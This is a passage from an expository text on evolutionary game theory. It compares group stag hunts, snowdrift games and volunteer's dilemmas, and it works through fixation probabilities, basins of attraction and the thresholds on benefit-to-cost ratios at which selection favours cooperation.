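For groups of five with b/e between 3 and 15, neither a single cooperator nor a single defector is as likely to take over the population as a neutral mutant, and the strategy with the higher fixation probability is more common in the long run. With b = 6 and e = 1 in a population of 1,000 with w = 0.0001, ρC is about 0.00097 and ρD about 0.00095, both a little under the neutral 0.001. With rare mutations, the population cooperates about 50.5 per cent of the time. If b/e is between 1 and 3, full cooperation is still a stable state of the replicator dynamics, but a single defector is more likely than a neutral mutant to take over.

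These thresholds assume that e is the same for every cooperator. They change if the hunters split a fixed total cost, since someone who hunts alone then bears all of it.

### The one-third law for groups

Kurokawa and Ihara expressed the condition for a lone cooperator through the position of the unstable mixture. Because x* = (e/b)^(1/(d−1)), the ratio e/b equals x* raised to the power d − 1. Replacing e/b in the condition e/b < 2/[d(d + 1)] gives

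x* < {2/[d(d + 1)]}^(1/(d−1)).

The right-hand side is 1/3 in pairs, which gives the one-third law, and it rises to 0.41 in groups of three, 0.51 in groups of five and 0.64 in groups of ten.

Kurokawa and Ihara were not studying hunts. Their players were reciprocators and defectors in a prisoner's dilemma that a group of d plays repeatedly, and the strictest kind of reciprocator shows why the same rule applies. Suppose contributing costs 1 per round and returns an amount a, smaller than 1, to every member including the contributor. A strict reciprocator contributes in the first round and goes on contributing only as long as everyone else does. If its group contains even one defector, the reciprocator ends up 1 − a worse off than if it had defected, because it contributes once and then everybody stops. If all its groupmates are reciprocators, the group contributes for all m rounds, and the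 rounds after the first add (m − 1)(da − 1) to its payoff. The gains from switching are therefore those of a strict stag hunt with

e = 1 − a and b = (m − 1)(da − 1).

The rule does not hold for all group games, because the underlying condition is an integral over all shares of cooperators, as *Fixation in large populations* (2014) points out. A single point can replace that integral only if the curve's shape is known, as in the strict stag hunt, where every gain but the last is the same.

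### Favoured with the smaller basin of attraction

A state's basin of attraction is the range of starting mixtures of strategies from which a very large population moves to that state. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) explains that in two-player games, the strategy with the higher fixation probability under weak selection also has the larger basin.

In larger groups the two criteria can favour different strategies. With d = 5 and b/e = 6, defection's basin covers 64 per cent of all starting mixtures and cooperation's only 36 per cent, but selection favours cooperation because b/e exceeds 5. The comparison of ρC with ρD depends on the size of the gains and losses as well as where they occur. A cooperator loses at most e below x*, while its advantage above x* rises steeply to 5e when everyone cooperates. The area between the cooperator's payoff advantage and zero is 0.51e below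 x* and 0.71e above it.

A very large population that starts with half its members cooperating will therefore end in defection, while a finite population with rare mutations will cooperate slightly more often than not over a long time. The starting point matters only in the very large population, because in the finite one chance eventually carries both cooperating and defecting mutants across the dividing line.

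The gap widens quickly with group size. Cooperation has the larger basin only if b/e exceeds 2^(d−1), which is 16 in groups of five and 512 in groups of ten. In groups of ten with b/e = 100, x* is 0.60, so defection has the larger basin. Yet all three weak-selection conditions hold, and a lone cooperator takes over more often than a neutral mutant would.

### Larger groups

With b/e fixed at 6, the dividing line x* rises from 17 per cent cooperators in pairs to 41 per cent in groups of three, 64 per cent in groups of five and 82 per cent in groups of ten. Kurokawa and Ihara's limit on x* also rises with group size, but more slowly. As a result, x* is well below the limit in pairs, exactly at it in groups of three and above it in groups of five.

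Kroumi and Lessard proved that larger groups make it harder, at any mutation rate, for weak selection to favour cooperation, and that in large enough groups weak selection can favour only defection. Their explanation is that a cooperator is rewarded only if all its partners cooperate, which seldom happens in a large group.

Group size does not affect whether full cooperation is stable. When everybody else cooperates, a defector loses b and saves e in a group of a hundred just as in a pair. But larger groups make the population less able to recover from a few defections. With b/e = 6 and groups of twenty, x* is 0.91, so cooperation collapses if chance or mutation turns more than about 9 per cent of the population into defectors.

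The conclusion depends on holding b fixed. To keep cooperation favoured, the benefit per member must grow in proportion to d, and to give a lone cooperator a better than neutral chance of taking over, it must grow roughly with the square of d. Some shared projects yield more per member in a larger group. In the repeated game above, every additional contributor adds a to everyone's payoff in each round, so b rises with d. With a = 0.6, a lone strict reciprocator has a better than neutral chance of taking over if the game lasts more than seven rounds in pairs, or more than four in groups of three. The threshold is lowest in groups of four, at about 3.9 rounds, and rises to 5.4 in groups of ten. Kurokawa and Ihara likewise concluded that, under certain conditions, larger groups can make it easier for cooperation to evolve.

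### A threshold below the group size

Few real hunts fail because one member stays behind. The model of Pacheco and colleagues allows for this by requiring M cooperators in a group of d, where M can be smaller than d. Each cooperator pays e into a pool. If at least M members pay, the pool is multiplied by a factor F and shared equally among all d members, whether or not they paid. If fewer pay, the contributions are lost.

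What a player gains by cooperating depends on how many of its groupmates already do:

- With fewer than M − 1 cooperating groupmates, the player loses e.
- With exactly M − 1, the player's contribution releases the return on all M contributions, and the gain is MFe/d − e.
- With M or more, the player adds only its own contribution to the return, and the gain is Fe/d − e.

The player's decision therefore matters most at the threshold. Pacheco and colleagues wrote the average gain as

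g(x) = e[(F/d)R(x) − 1],

where R(x) is the probability that at least M groupmates cooperate plus M times the probability that exactly M − 1 do. In the supplement to their paper they proved that, for thresholds between 1 and d, R(x) rises from 0 to a single peak at x = M/d and then falls to 1 at x = 1. Everything else follows from comparing that curve with d/F.

If the curve's peak is below d/F, cooperating never gives a higher average payoff than defecting, and everybody ends up defecting. If F is large enough for the peak to be above d/F but smaller than d, the curve crosses that level twice. The lower crossing, between 0 and M/d, is an unstable dividing point, and the upper one, between M/d and 1, is a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors. If F is larger than d, only the lower crossing remains, and a population that starts above it moves to full cooperation.

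"Three in a boat, two must row" is the smallest example, with d = 3 and M = 2. R(x) = 4x − 3x² peaks at 4/3 when two thirds of the population row, so rowing can persist only if F exceeds 2.25. The table sets e = 1.

| F | Gain if no one else rows | Gain if one other rows | Gain if both others row | Outcome in a large population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0.33 | −0.33 | Nobody rows |
| 2.4 | −1 | 0.6 | −0.2 | Nobody rows if fewer than 50% do at the start; otherwise 83% end up rowing |
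| 3.6 | −1 | 1.4 | 0.2 | Nobody rows if fewer than 26% do at the start; otherwise everybody ends up rowing |

At F = 2.4 the population first faces a coordination problem, because rowing is not worthwhile until it is common. Then it faces a free-riding problem, because a third rower would lose more from the effort than they gained, so some members rest while others row. At F = 2 a second rower still gains, but boats with exactly one other rower are never common enough to make up for the losses from rowing in other boats.

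Compared with a pool that pays out however few contribute, a threshold can either help or hinder cooperation. Without a threshold, nobody cooperates in the long run if F is below d, and everybody does if F is above d. If two of three rowers are required, some rowing can survive at F = 2.4, because a member whose effort decides whether the boat moves has more to gain. But at F = 3.6, cooperation no longer succeeds from every starting point. Requiring all three rowers strengthens both effects. Any F above 1 then makes full cooperation stable, but at F = 3.6 the share of cooperators that must be exceeded at the start for cooperation to succeed rises from 26 to 53 per cent.

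When M = d, R(x) is d x^(d−1) and the model becomes the strict stag hunt, with F in place of b/e. Peña and colleagues showed that the pattern for lower thresholds also holds for any benefit that first accelerates and then levels off as cooperators are added, if each cooperator pays a fixed cost and a lone cooperator loses by paying it.

The lionesses of Etosha fit the case of four hunters and a threshold of three, if we accept the model's payoffs. When F = 3.2, a third lioness who joins two others makes a net gain of 1.4 times her cost, while a fourth loses 0.2 times hers, even though the group catches more. Cooperation then persists only if more than 50 per cent of the population cooperates at the start, and it settles at about 95 per cent. If F were above 4, the fourth lioness would also gain, and a population that started with enough cooperators would end with every lioness hunting.

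It is unclear which of these cases applies to real predators. Pacheco and colleagues cite evidence from several species that the average amount of meat per hunter first falls and then rises with party size, but biologists dispute whether this holds after subtracting the energy used in the hunt. They also suggest that free-riding may matter more for lions in richer environments, where prides are larger and a hunt gains little from every member taking part. Counting hunters also leaves out their roles. Gokhale and Traulsen note that some lionesses regularly take the left wing, the right wing or the centre, and that hunts succeed more often when these lionesses hold their preferred positions. If groups form at random, one can average the payoffs over the possible arrangements and again count only cooperators, but this doesn't work when some individuals meet more often than others.

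Both the barrier and the stable mixture are results for very large populations. Pacheco and colleagues found that in populations barely larger than a single group, cooperators do worse than defectors at every frequency.

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Zealots lower coordination barriers but undermine cooperation in multiplayer games*, added a minority who always cooperate to group stag hunts. These zealots made it easier for cooperation to emerge but reduced the level at which it settled. The rowing example with F = 2.4 shows how both effects can arise. If 10 per cent of the population always row, only 44 per cent of the others have to row for the total to reach the dividing line at one half. But the zealots also count towards the total at the stable mixture, so the share of rowers among everyone else there drops from 83 to 81 per cent.

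## The group snowdrift game: a shared cost and a benefit one member can provide

In the group snowdrift game, one cooperator is enough to provide a benefit b to each member, and the cooperators split the total cost c. If b is smaller than c, cooperating lowers a player's payoff whatever the others do, so cooperation dies out, even when the combined benefit to the group's d members, db, exceeds c. In all the examples below, b is larger than c.

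### The stable mixture

Suppose a share x of a very large population cooperates. A player's own cooperation brings about the benefit only if all d − 1 groupmates defect, which has probability (1 − x)^(d−1). To find the average cost, consider a random group. It bears the cost c if it has at least one cooperator, which has probability 1 − (1 − x)^d, and it has dx cooperators on average. Dividing the average cost per group by the average number of cooperators gives a cooperator's average share. The average gain from switching is therefore

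g(x) = b(1 − x)^(d−1) − c[1 − (1 − x)^d]/(dx),

which is zero when

(b/c) · d x(1 − x)^(d−1) = 1 − (1 − x)^d.

Zheng and colleagues derived this equation by summing the payoffs over all possible groups. The probability that a random group has exactly one cooperator is d x(1 − x)^(d−1), and the right-hand side is the probability that it has at least one. So the population settles where exactly one member shovels in a fraction c/b of the groups that clear their road. If b/c = 3, that fraction is one third.

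In pairs, this again gives the share 1 − c/(2b − c), which is 80 per cent if b/c = 3. Formulas also exist for groups of three and four, but larger groups generally need a numerical solution. For d = 5 and b/c = 3, x* is about 0.36, so about 10 per cent of groups have no cooperator, 30 per cent have one and 60 per cent have two or more.

Weesie and Franzen had published the same equation nine years earlier in *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma* (1998). Their players reason instead of evolving, and x* is the probability with which each volunteers at equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing it. Their examples include bystanders who protect the victim of a crime, where each is less likely to be hurt if more of them step in, and diners who complain about a smoker and feel less embarrassed if others complain too. They also considered volunteers who draw lots for who bears all of c. A player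 with k fellow volunteers then bears c with probability 1/(k + 1), so the average cost is the same as under equal sharing. Evolutionary models use average payoffs, so their results for the shared cost also hold for the lottery.

Zheng and colleagues checked the equation by simulating populations of 2,000 and 5,000 individuals. In each step, two individuals each play in a random group, and the first compares its payoff with the second's. If the second earned more, the first copies the second's strategy with a probability equal to the payoff difference divided by b. The simulated shares of cooperators agreed well with the equation for groups of two to ten and a wide range of costs.

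### Larger groups and costlier jobs

The table gives the share of cooperators at the stable mixture.

| Group size d | b/c = 1.5 | b/c = 3 | b/c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 3 | 30% | 58% | 80% |
| 5 | 17% | 36% | 57% |
| 10 | 8% | 19% | 32% |
| 20 | 4% | 9% | 17% |

Cooperation falls as the cost rises relative to the benefit and as the group grows. Souza, Pacheco and Santos (2009), in *Evolution of cooperation under N-person snowdrift games*, found the same pattern in groups of up to 100. In a larger group somebody else is more likely to do the job, so a player's effort makes a difference less often. The player's share of the cost falls too, but more slowly.

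In large groups, x* is roughly proportional to 1/d, so the average number of cooperators per group hardly changes as the group grows. Call this number y. *The dynamics of casual groups can keep free-riders at bay* shows that y solves

c/b = y/(e^y − 1),

where the e in this formula is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718, and not a cost. If b/c = 3, a large group has 1.9 cooperators on average, whether it has a hundred members or a thousand. Zheng and colleagues had given a simpler formula for large groups, but it is accurate only when c is close to b. At b/c = 3 it predicts 0.8 cooperators.

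Weesie and Franzen proved that the chance that at least one member does the job falls as the group grows, towards a limit of 1 − e^(−y). A larger group has more potential volunteers, but not enough to make up for its members' reluctance. If b/c = 3, the job gets done in 96 per cent of pairs, 90 per cent of groups of five and 85 per cent of very large groups.

Members of larger groups can still be better off. The average payoff in the population is the payoff under full cooperation, b − c/d, multiplied by the chance that the group does the job. With b = 3 and c = 1, it rises from 2.40 in pairs to 2.51 in groups of five, because more people benefit from each job. Under full cooperation it would rise from 2.50 to 2.80, so free-riding reduces the average payoff by 4 per cent in pairs and 10 per cent in groups of five.

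### Where the harmonic number comes from

Under weak selection in a large population, ρC exceeds ρD when the gains from switching add up to more than zero. In groups of five, the gains are

b − c, −c/2, −c/3, −c/4, −c/5.

The benefit appears only once, because a player's choice decides whether the job gets done only when all the groupmates defect. A cost appears in every entry: c if the player would be the only cooperator, c/2 if the player would be the second, and so on down to c/5. These add up to 2.28c. For any group size the sum is

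b − c(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/d) = b − cH_d,

so selection favours cooperation when b/c exceeds the harmonic number H_d. Du, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations*, state this condition for populations whose members imitate one another. Kroumi and Lessard obtain it from their model when mutations are rare and payoffs are constant.

The total cost to a group is c, however many cooperators share it. The figure 2.28c is the sum of one cooperator's share of that cost in five cases, with zero, one, two, three or four other cooperators in the group. These cases have equal weight when averaged over all fractions of cooperators in the population. In the four cases with other cooperators, the group would have received the benefit even if this player had not cooperated.

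### Three thresholds for b/c

The other two comparisons use the same gains with unequal weights. The condition for a lone defector to take over less often than a neutral mutant uses the weights 1, 2 and so on up to d. When k + 1 cooperators share the cost, each pays c/(k + 1). The weight on that gain is k + 1, so each of the d terms subtracts c. The weighted sum is b − dc, which is positive only if b/c exceeds d.

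For a lone cooperator to take over more often than a neutral mutant, the weights run from d down to 1. Because the two sets of weights add up to d + 1, the sum is

(d + 1)(b − cH_d) − (b − dc) = db − c[(d + 1)H_d − d].

It is positive when b/c exceeds (1 + 1/d)H_d − 1. The table lists the smallest b/c that meets each condition in a large population.

| Group size d | ρC > 1/N | ρC > ρD | ρD < 1/N |
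|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.44 | 1.83 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.74 | 2.28 | 5 |
| 10 | 2.22 | 2.93 | 10 |
| 100 | 4.24 | 5.19 | 100 |

In pairs, the stable mixture contains one third, one half and two thirds cooperators at these three values of b/c. Selection therefore favours cooperation in pairs exactly when most players cooperate at the mixture. This is not true of larger groups. With d = 5 and b/c = 3, selection favours cooperation although only 36 per cent of players cooperate at the mixture, because selection also depends on how much players gain or lose by cooperating at other shares of cooperators.

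### Easy to start, hard to keep

In groups of five, a lone cooperator needs b/c above 1.74 to be more likely than a neutral mutant to take over the population, while cooperators need b/c above 5 to resist a lone defector. In the stag hunt, cooperation is harder to start than to keep, with thresholds of 15 and 3.

This is because a snowdrift cooperator makes the most difference when cooperators are rare, and that stage has the most influence on whether a lone cooperator takes over. The table shows what a cooperator in a group of five meets on average, with the stages of each takeover weighted by their influence on the outcome.

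| Stages that count most | Chance that no groupmate cooperates | Average cost of cooperating | b/c needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators rare (lone cooperator's takeover) | 1/3 | 0.58c | 1.74 |
| All shares equally | 1/5 | 0.46c | 2.28 |
| Cooperators common (lone defector's takeover) | 1/15 | 0.33c | 5 |

A cooperator's average cost falls by less than half from the top row to the bottom row, because more people share the work. The chance that their effort is needed falls to a fifth, so the benefit must be much larger to make up for the cost.

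When b/c is between 1.74 and 5, a lone mutant of either strategy is more likely to take over than a neutral one. With b = 3 and c = 1 in a population of 1,000 with w = 0.0001, ρC is about 0.00102 and ρD about 0.00101, both slightly above the neutral 0.001. With rare mutations, the population cooperates about 50.4 per cent of the time.

Full cooperation is not evolutionarily stable under the stricter definition for finite populations even when b/c is above 5, because a single defector among cooperators gets b without shovelling and so always has higher fitness than they do. Its lineage is at a disadvantage only after it has spread, when more and more defectors are in groups where nobody shovels. If b/c exceeds d, this later disadvantage outweighs the early advantage, and the lineage is less likely to take over than a neutral one.

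### When one volunteer would gain but selection favours defection

If b/c is between 1 and H_d, a player whose groupmates all defect gains by doing the job alone, yet under weak selection defection is the commoner strategy in the long run. Take groups of five with b = 2 and c = 1. The gains from switching are then

1, −0.5, −0.33, −0.25, −0.2.

The lone volunteer gains 1, but the four losses add up to 1.28, so the sum is negative. In a very large population, cooperators have the higher average payoff when they make up less than 26 per cent, and the population settles at that share. The area between the curve of their payoff advantage and zero is 0.11 below 26 per cent and 0.16 above it, where they are at a disadvantage. Each loss is smaller than the lone volunteer's gain, but cooperators lose over a much wider range of shares.

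With the same payoffs, a population of 1,000 with w = 0.0001 and rare mutations cooperates 49.9 per cent of the time, so full defection is slightly more common.

In groups of five, if b/c is between 1 and 1.74, the first cooperators earn more than the defectors around them, but their lineage is less likely to take over than a neutral one because its advantage disappears too soon. At b/c = 1.5, for example, the mixture contains only 17 per cent cooperators, and a cooperating lineage has to spread against selection from there to 100 per cent.

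This free-riding range, from 1 to H_d, widens with group size. H_d is 1.5 in pairs, 2.28 in groups of five and 2.93 in groups of ten.

### How fast the requirement grows

Adding one member to a group of d − 1 raises H_d by only 1/d. Doubling the group raises it by at most about 0.69, and for large groups H_d is close to ln d + 0.58. If b/c = 10, selection favours cooperation in groups of up to 12,366 members, provided the population is far larger than the group. In the stag hunt with b/e = 10, selection favours cooperation only in groups of at most nine.

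The harmonic number nevertheless has no upper limit. Kroumi and Lessard conclude that with constant payoffs, weak selection cannot favour cooperation in large enough groups, however large the fixed ratio b/c. The three conditions fail at very different sizes. If b/c = 3:

- cooperators resist a lone defector (ρD < 1/N) only in pairs;
- selection favours cooperation (ρC > ρD) in groups of up to ten;
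- a lone cooperator is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant (ρC > 1/N) in groups of up to 25.

In a very large population, by contrast, some cooperators persist at any group size, although their share shrinks towards zero.

This assumes that b and c stay the same as the group grows. The assumption suits a road, because every driver can use it once it is clear and clearing it takes the same work however many drivers are waiting. If the members instead had to divide a fixed total benefit B, each would receive B/d, and selection would favour cooperation only if B/c exceeded d·H_d, which is 11.4 for groups of five and 29.3 for groups of ten. If b stays fixed but the total cost of the job is cd, b/c must exceed the same threshold.

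Group size can also vary between games. *The dynamics of casual groups can keep free-riders at bay* studies people who keep joining and leaving groups and are sometimes alone. Someone who is alone gains b − c by doing the job. Suppose half of all games involve one person and half involve a pair. When everyone else cooperates, switching to cooperation gains b − c in the solitary games and loses c/2 in the pairs. If b exceeds 1.5c, the average is positive, and free-riders disappear in a very large population. With pairs alone, b/c = 1.5 would leave the population half cooperators and half defectors. Under weak selection in a large finite population, the mixture also lowers the b/c threshold for ρC > ρD from 1.5 to about 1.17.

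## Which matters more, the rule for the benefit or the rule for the cost

In a large population, weak selection favours cooperation in the stag hunt if b/e exceeds d, and in the snowdrift game if b/c exceeds H_d. For groups of five, these thresholds are 5 and 2.28. The games differ in two rules. The stag hunt needs all five players to cooperate to produce the benefit, while the snowdrift game needs only one. Each hunter also gives up e however many others hunt, while shovellers split c. Changing one rule at a time shows that the whole gap between the thresholds comes from the cost rule, so the stag hunt's threshold is not higher because it needs everybody.

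### Why intermediate benefits cancel

Suppose that in a group with j cooperators every member receives a benefit v_j and each cooperator pays p_j. A player with k cooperating groupmates gets v_k by defecting. By cooperating, the player raises the number of cooperators to k + 1, receives v_(k+1) and pays p_(k+1). The gain from switching, as Peña and colleagues write it for public goods games in general, is therefore a step in the benefit minus a cost:

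g_k = v_(k+1) − v_k − p_(k+1).

If mutations are rare and N is large, selection favours cooperation (ρC > ρD) when these gains add up to more than zero. For a group of three the sum is

(v_1 − v_0 − p_1) + (v_2 − v_1 − p_2) + (v_3 − v_2 − p_3).

Both v_1 and v_2 appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they drop out. The same happens in groups of any size, which leaves the condition

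v_d − v_0 > p_1 + p_2 + ... + p_d.

The left side is the benefit in a group of all cooperators minus the benefit in a group of all defectors. The right side adds up the cost to one cooperator in a group with one cooperator, in a group with two, and so on up to d. This sum arises because every gain has equal weight, and no real group ever bears it.

The benefit may arrive with the first cooperator, so that later ones add nothing, or only with the last. Either way, the benefits added over the d steps sum to the same total. The costs do not cancel, because a cooperator bears a cost at every step.

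The cancellation requires that cooperators and defectors in the same group receive the same benefit. If cooperators get something extra, one can subtract it from their cost. It also requires equal weights, so it does not extend to the comparisons with a neutral mutant. A lone cooperator is more likely than a neutral mutant to take over if

v_1 + v_2 + ... + v_d − d v_0 > d p_1 + (d − 1) p_2 + ... + p_d,

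and here every intermediate benefit counts in the cooperator's favour. The condition for cooperators to resist a lone defector (ρD < 1/N) is

d v_d − (v_0 + v_1 + ... + v_(d−1)) > p_1 + 2 p_2 + ... + d p_d,

and here the intermediate benefits count against cooperation, because a defector among a few cooperators enjoys them too.

### The potential function

The same sum has a meaning in ordinary game theory. Start with a group of defectors and let its members switch to cooperation one at a time, adding up what each gains by switching. After j switches the running total is

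P(j) = v_j − v_0 − (p_1 + ... + p_j).

Whenever one player changes strategy, P changes by the same amount as that player's payoff, which makes P an exact potential. Robert Rosenthal constructed an exact potential in 1973 for games in which a player's payoff depends only on how many players choose the same action, a class that includes every symmetric game with two actions. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley developed the general theory of potential games in a 1996 paper. If players keep switching whenever they gain by it, P rises with each switch, so the switching must end at a peak of P, where nobody gains by changing alone.

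Selection favours cooperation when P(d) is greater than P(0), which is zero. The table shows P for groups of five in which each cooperator pays e = 1 and every member receives b = 6 if the group has at least M cooperators.

| Threshold M | P(0) | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | 1 |

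Five rational players would stop at one cooperator in the top row, at none or three in the middle row, and at none or five in the bottom row. A finite population with rare mutations instead spends nearly all its time with everyone defecting or everyone cooperating. Every path from the first state to the second climbs by 1 in total, whatever the threshold. Under weak selection, ρC/ρD is approximately exp(wN P(d)/d).

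Selection can favour defection even when everybody would be better off cooperating, because the potential P includes only what a player gains from their own switch and leaves out what the other four members gain from it.

### Fixed costs: every threshold gives the same answer

When each cooperator bears a cost e and the benefit is b once there are at least M cooperators, the condition is b > de for every M. The stag hunt is the case M = d. The case M = 1 is the volunteer's dilemma. Diekmann (1985) introduced it in *Volunteer's Dilemma* as a model of the "diffusion of responsibility" that the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané described in 1968. One volunteer provides the good for everybody, and every further volunteer bears the full cost without adding to the benefit. In biology, for example, one animal's alarm call warns the whole group of a predator, and a second caller also takes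 a risk.

The average gain in the volunteer's dilemma is b(1 − x)^(d−1) − e, so a very large population settles at

x* = 1 − (e/b)^(1/(d−1)).

The share of cooperators at which the volunteer's dilemma settles is 1 minus the share at the stag hunt's unstable equilibrium. With b/e = 6 in groups of five, these shares are 36 and 64 per cent. Diekmann pointed out that players do badly at the mixed equilibrium of the volunteer's dilemma. Volunteers and non-volunteers earn the same there, so everyone expects b − e, which a player could have secured by volunteering for certain.

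The next table gives the value that b/e must exceed to meet each of the three weak-selection conditions in groups of five. Because the benefit appears only in the gain g_(M−1), b/e must exceed d(d + 1)/[2(d − M + 1)] for a lone cooperator, d for the comparison of the two strategies, and d(d + 1)/(2M) for resistance to a lone defector. The last column describes a very large population with b/e = 6.

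| Threshold M | ρC > 1/N | ρC > ρD | ρD < 1/N | Outcome in a very large population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 36% cooperate |
| 2 | 3.75 | 5 | 7.5 | 59% cooperate if more than 5% do at the start; otherwise nobody |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 79% if more than 21% at the start; otherwise nobody |
| 4 | 7.5 | 5 | 3.75 | 95% if more than 41% at the start; otherwise nobody |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 3 | Everybody if more than 64% at the start; otherwise nobody |

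The threshold determines whether cooperation is easy to start or easy to keep, and where a very large population ends up, but it does not affect which strategy is more common in the long run. With b = 6 and e = 1 in a population of 1,000 with w = 0.0001, a lone cooperator's probability of taking over falls from 0.00105 when M = 1 to 0.00097 when M = 5, and a lone defector's falls from 0.00103 to 0.00095. Takeovers of both kinds are rarer in the stag hunt, but the population cooperates about 50.5 per cent of the time in all five games.

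The equality holds exactly in a population of any size. Inserting the benefits and costs into the condition of Gokhale and Traulsen gives

(N − d)(v_d − v_0) > N(p_1 + ... + p_d) − d p_d,

which contains no intermediate benefits either. If the group is the whole population, the left-hand side is zero and the inequality fails for any positive costs, however large the benefit. Konrad and Morath (2020), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma in Finite Populations*, found the same for players who volunteer with some fixed probability. Of any two such types, the type that volunteers less often is commoner in the long run, because a volunteer never gains on the others: if its effort is needed, everyone else receives the same benefit without paying. In a population of two with a benefit of twice the cost, they calculate that players who never volunteer prevail over players who always do two thirds of the time.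 This share approaches one half as the benefit grows.

### Returns that depend on the number of contributors

The benefit can also grow with each contribution past the threshold. In the group hunt of Pacheco and colleagues, a pool multiplies the contributions by F if at least M members contribute. A fully cooperating group returns Fe to each member, and the d costs of e add up to de, so selection favours cooperation when F exceeds d, whatever M is. The same condition holds for a pool without a threshold. In the rowing example with F = 2.4, a very large population could keep 83 per cent of its members rowing, but in a finite population under weak selection, not rowing is more common because F is less than the group size of three.

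In *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, Christoph Hauert and Alex McAvoy let the multiplication factor itself change with the number of contributors. It starts at r_1 when one member contributes and moves in equal steps to r_d when everybody does. A rising factor represents economies of scale, and a falling factor diminishing returns. They found that selection favours cooperation if

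r_d > d(N − 1)/(N − d),

or simply r_d > d in a large population. In groups of eight drawn from 100 individuals, the factor with everyone contributing must exceed 8.6. The return to a lone contributor plays no part. Because of the cancellation, the result holds for any other path the factor might take between one contributor and d.

Two such games, both in groups of eight, differ in r_1 but have the same r_8 and fixed costs. The first has economies of scale, with r_1 = 1 and r_8 = 9. A contributor loses unless enough others contribute, and a very large population has an unstable mixture at 44 per cent cooperators, as in a stag hunt. The second has diminishing returns, with r_1 = 13 and r_8 = 9. A lone contributor gains but an eighth one loses, and a very large population settles at 63 per cent cooperators, as in a snowdrift game. The comparison of ρC with ρD gives the same result in both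 games because it depends on r_8 and the fixed costs. Hauert and McAvoy show that a lone cooperator is more likely than a neutral mutant to take over if 2r_d + r_1 exceeds 3d, and that a lone defector is less likely to if 4r_d − r_1 exceeds 3d. A lone mutant of either strategy is therefore less likely than a neutral one to take over in the first game, and more likely in the second.

In their model, unlike in most group games, the gains from switching rise or fall in equal steps. The average gain is therefore a straight line in x, and the rules of one half and one third for the position of x* hold in groups of any size. With economies of scale, selection favours cooperation exactly when cooperation has the larger basin of attraction, unlike in the strict stag hunt.

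### Costs that depend on success

A threshold can matter if it changes what cooperators pay. In the economic variant, cooperators pay e only when the group reaches the threshold M, much as some crowdfunding campaigns return the money if they miss their target. Cooperators then pay in groups with M to d cooperators, which is d − M + 1 cases, so the condition falls from b > de to b > (d − M + 1)e. In groups of five, this is b > 5e for the volunteer's dilemma, b > 3e for a threshold of three, and b > e for the stag hunt. Peña and colleagues also mention the reverse arrangement, where cooperators pay only if the group fails. There are M − 1 such cases, so the condition is b > (M − 1)e, and a higher threshold makes cooperation harder to favour.

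Du and colleagues analyse a harsher game, a simplified form of the collective-risk dilemma, in which a group must invest enough to avert a shared loss. Every player starts with an endowment. Cooperators invest all of it and defectors keep it, but if fewer than M members invest, everybody loses everything, so cooperators in a failed group end up no worse off than defectors. The condition on the multiplication factor becomes F > d − M, where d is the group size. In groups of ten with a threshold of seven, a factor above 3 is enough, compared with 10 in the game of Pacheco and colleagues.

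### Sharing a job that needs several people

Shared costs bring the threshold into the cost rule in another way. Souza and colleagues note that one person often cannot do a whole job. A single villager can't build an Amish church, and a few people cannot finish a wall of sandbags before the river rises, but once there are enough workers, each extra one reduces everyone's share. In their model the job costs c in total and needs at least M cooperators, so each can contribute at most c/M. If j cooperators reach the threshold, each contributes c/j. If they fall short, each contributes c/M and the effort is wasted.

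They proved that, for thresholds between 1 and d, a very large population has two mixed equilibria if b/c is above a critical value and none if it is below. As in the stag hunt of Pacheco and colleagues, the lower equilibrium, x_L, is a coordination point that the initial share of cooperators must exceed for cooperation to become established, and the upper one, x_R, is a stable coexistence point. Raising the threshold moves both points up, so cooperation becomes harder to establish but more widespread once established.

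The critical b/c falls as M rises. It can be below 1 because a benefit smaller than the cost of the whole job may still exceed one person's share of that cost. In groups of five with M = 3, the critical b/c is about 0.8.

For the comparison of ρC with ρD, add up what a cooperator pays. In groups with 1 to M cooperators the payment is c/M each time, which makes c in total. After that come c/(M + 1), c/(M + 2) and so on up to c/d. The condition is therefore

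b/c > 1 + H_d − H_M.

The threshold is H_d for M = 1, as in the ordinary snowdrift game, and 1 for M = d. The table lists the thresholds and the two equilibria at b/c = 2 for groups of five.

| Threshold M | b/c needed for ρC > ρD | Coordination point x_L at b/c = 2 | Coexistence point x_R at b/c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.28 | None | 26% |
| 2 | 1.78 | 8% | 59% |
| 3 | 1.45 | 21% | 83% |
| 4 | 1.20 | 37% | 97% |
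| 5 | 1 | 56% | None; everybody cooperates |

At b/c = 2, selection favours defection if one shoveller is enough, but favours cooperation if the job needs two or more. If it needs three (M = 3) and b/c is between 0.8 and 1.45, cooperators can persist in a very large population that starts with enough of them, but defection is more common in a finite population.

### Why the stag hunt now looks easier

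With shared costs, the stag hunt requires b/c > 1 and the snowdrift game requires b/c > 2.28, which reverses their order from the usual comparison, where the thresholds were 5 and 2.28. The stag hunt is still the same game. In the model of Souza and colleagues with M = d, each hunter's cost is always c/5, so e = c/5 and b/e > 5 is equivalent to b/c > 1. The threshold changed because c measures the work of the whole hunt, while e measures the work of one hunter.

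The fairer unit depends on what one wants to hold constant. The stag hunt is the harder game if a hunter and a lone shoveller give up the same amount, but the easier one if five hunters and five shovellers do the same total amount of work, because a hunter never loses more than a fifth of that total, while a lone shoveller bears all of it. The three criteria do not all move in the same direction. The next table gives the smallest b/c for each in groups of five with shared costs.

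| Threshold M | ρC > 1/N | ρC > ρD | ρD < 1/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (snowdrift game) | 1.74 | 2.28 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.55 | 1.78 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 1.57 | 1.45 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 1.85 | 1.20 | 0.88 |
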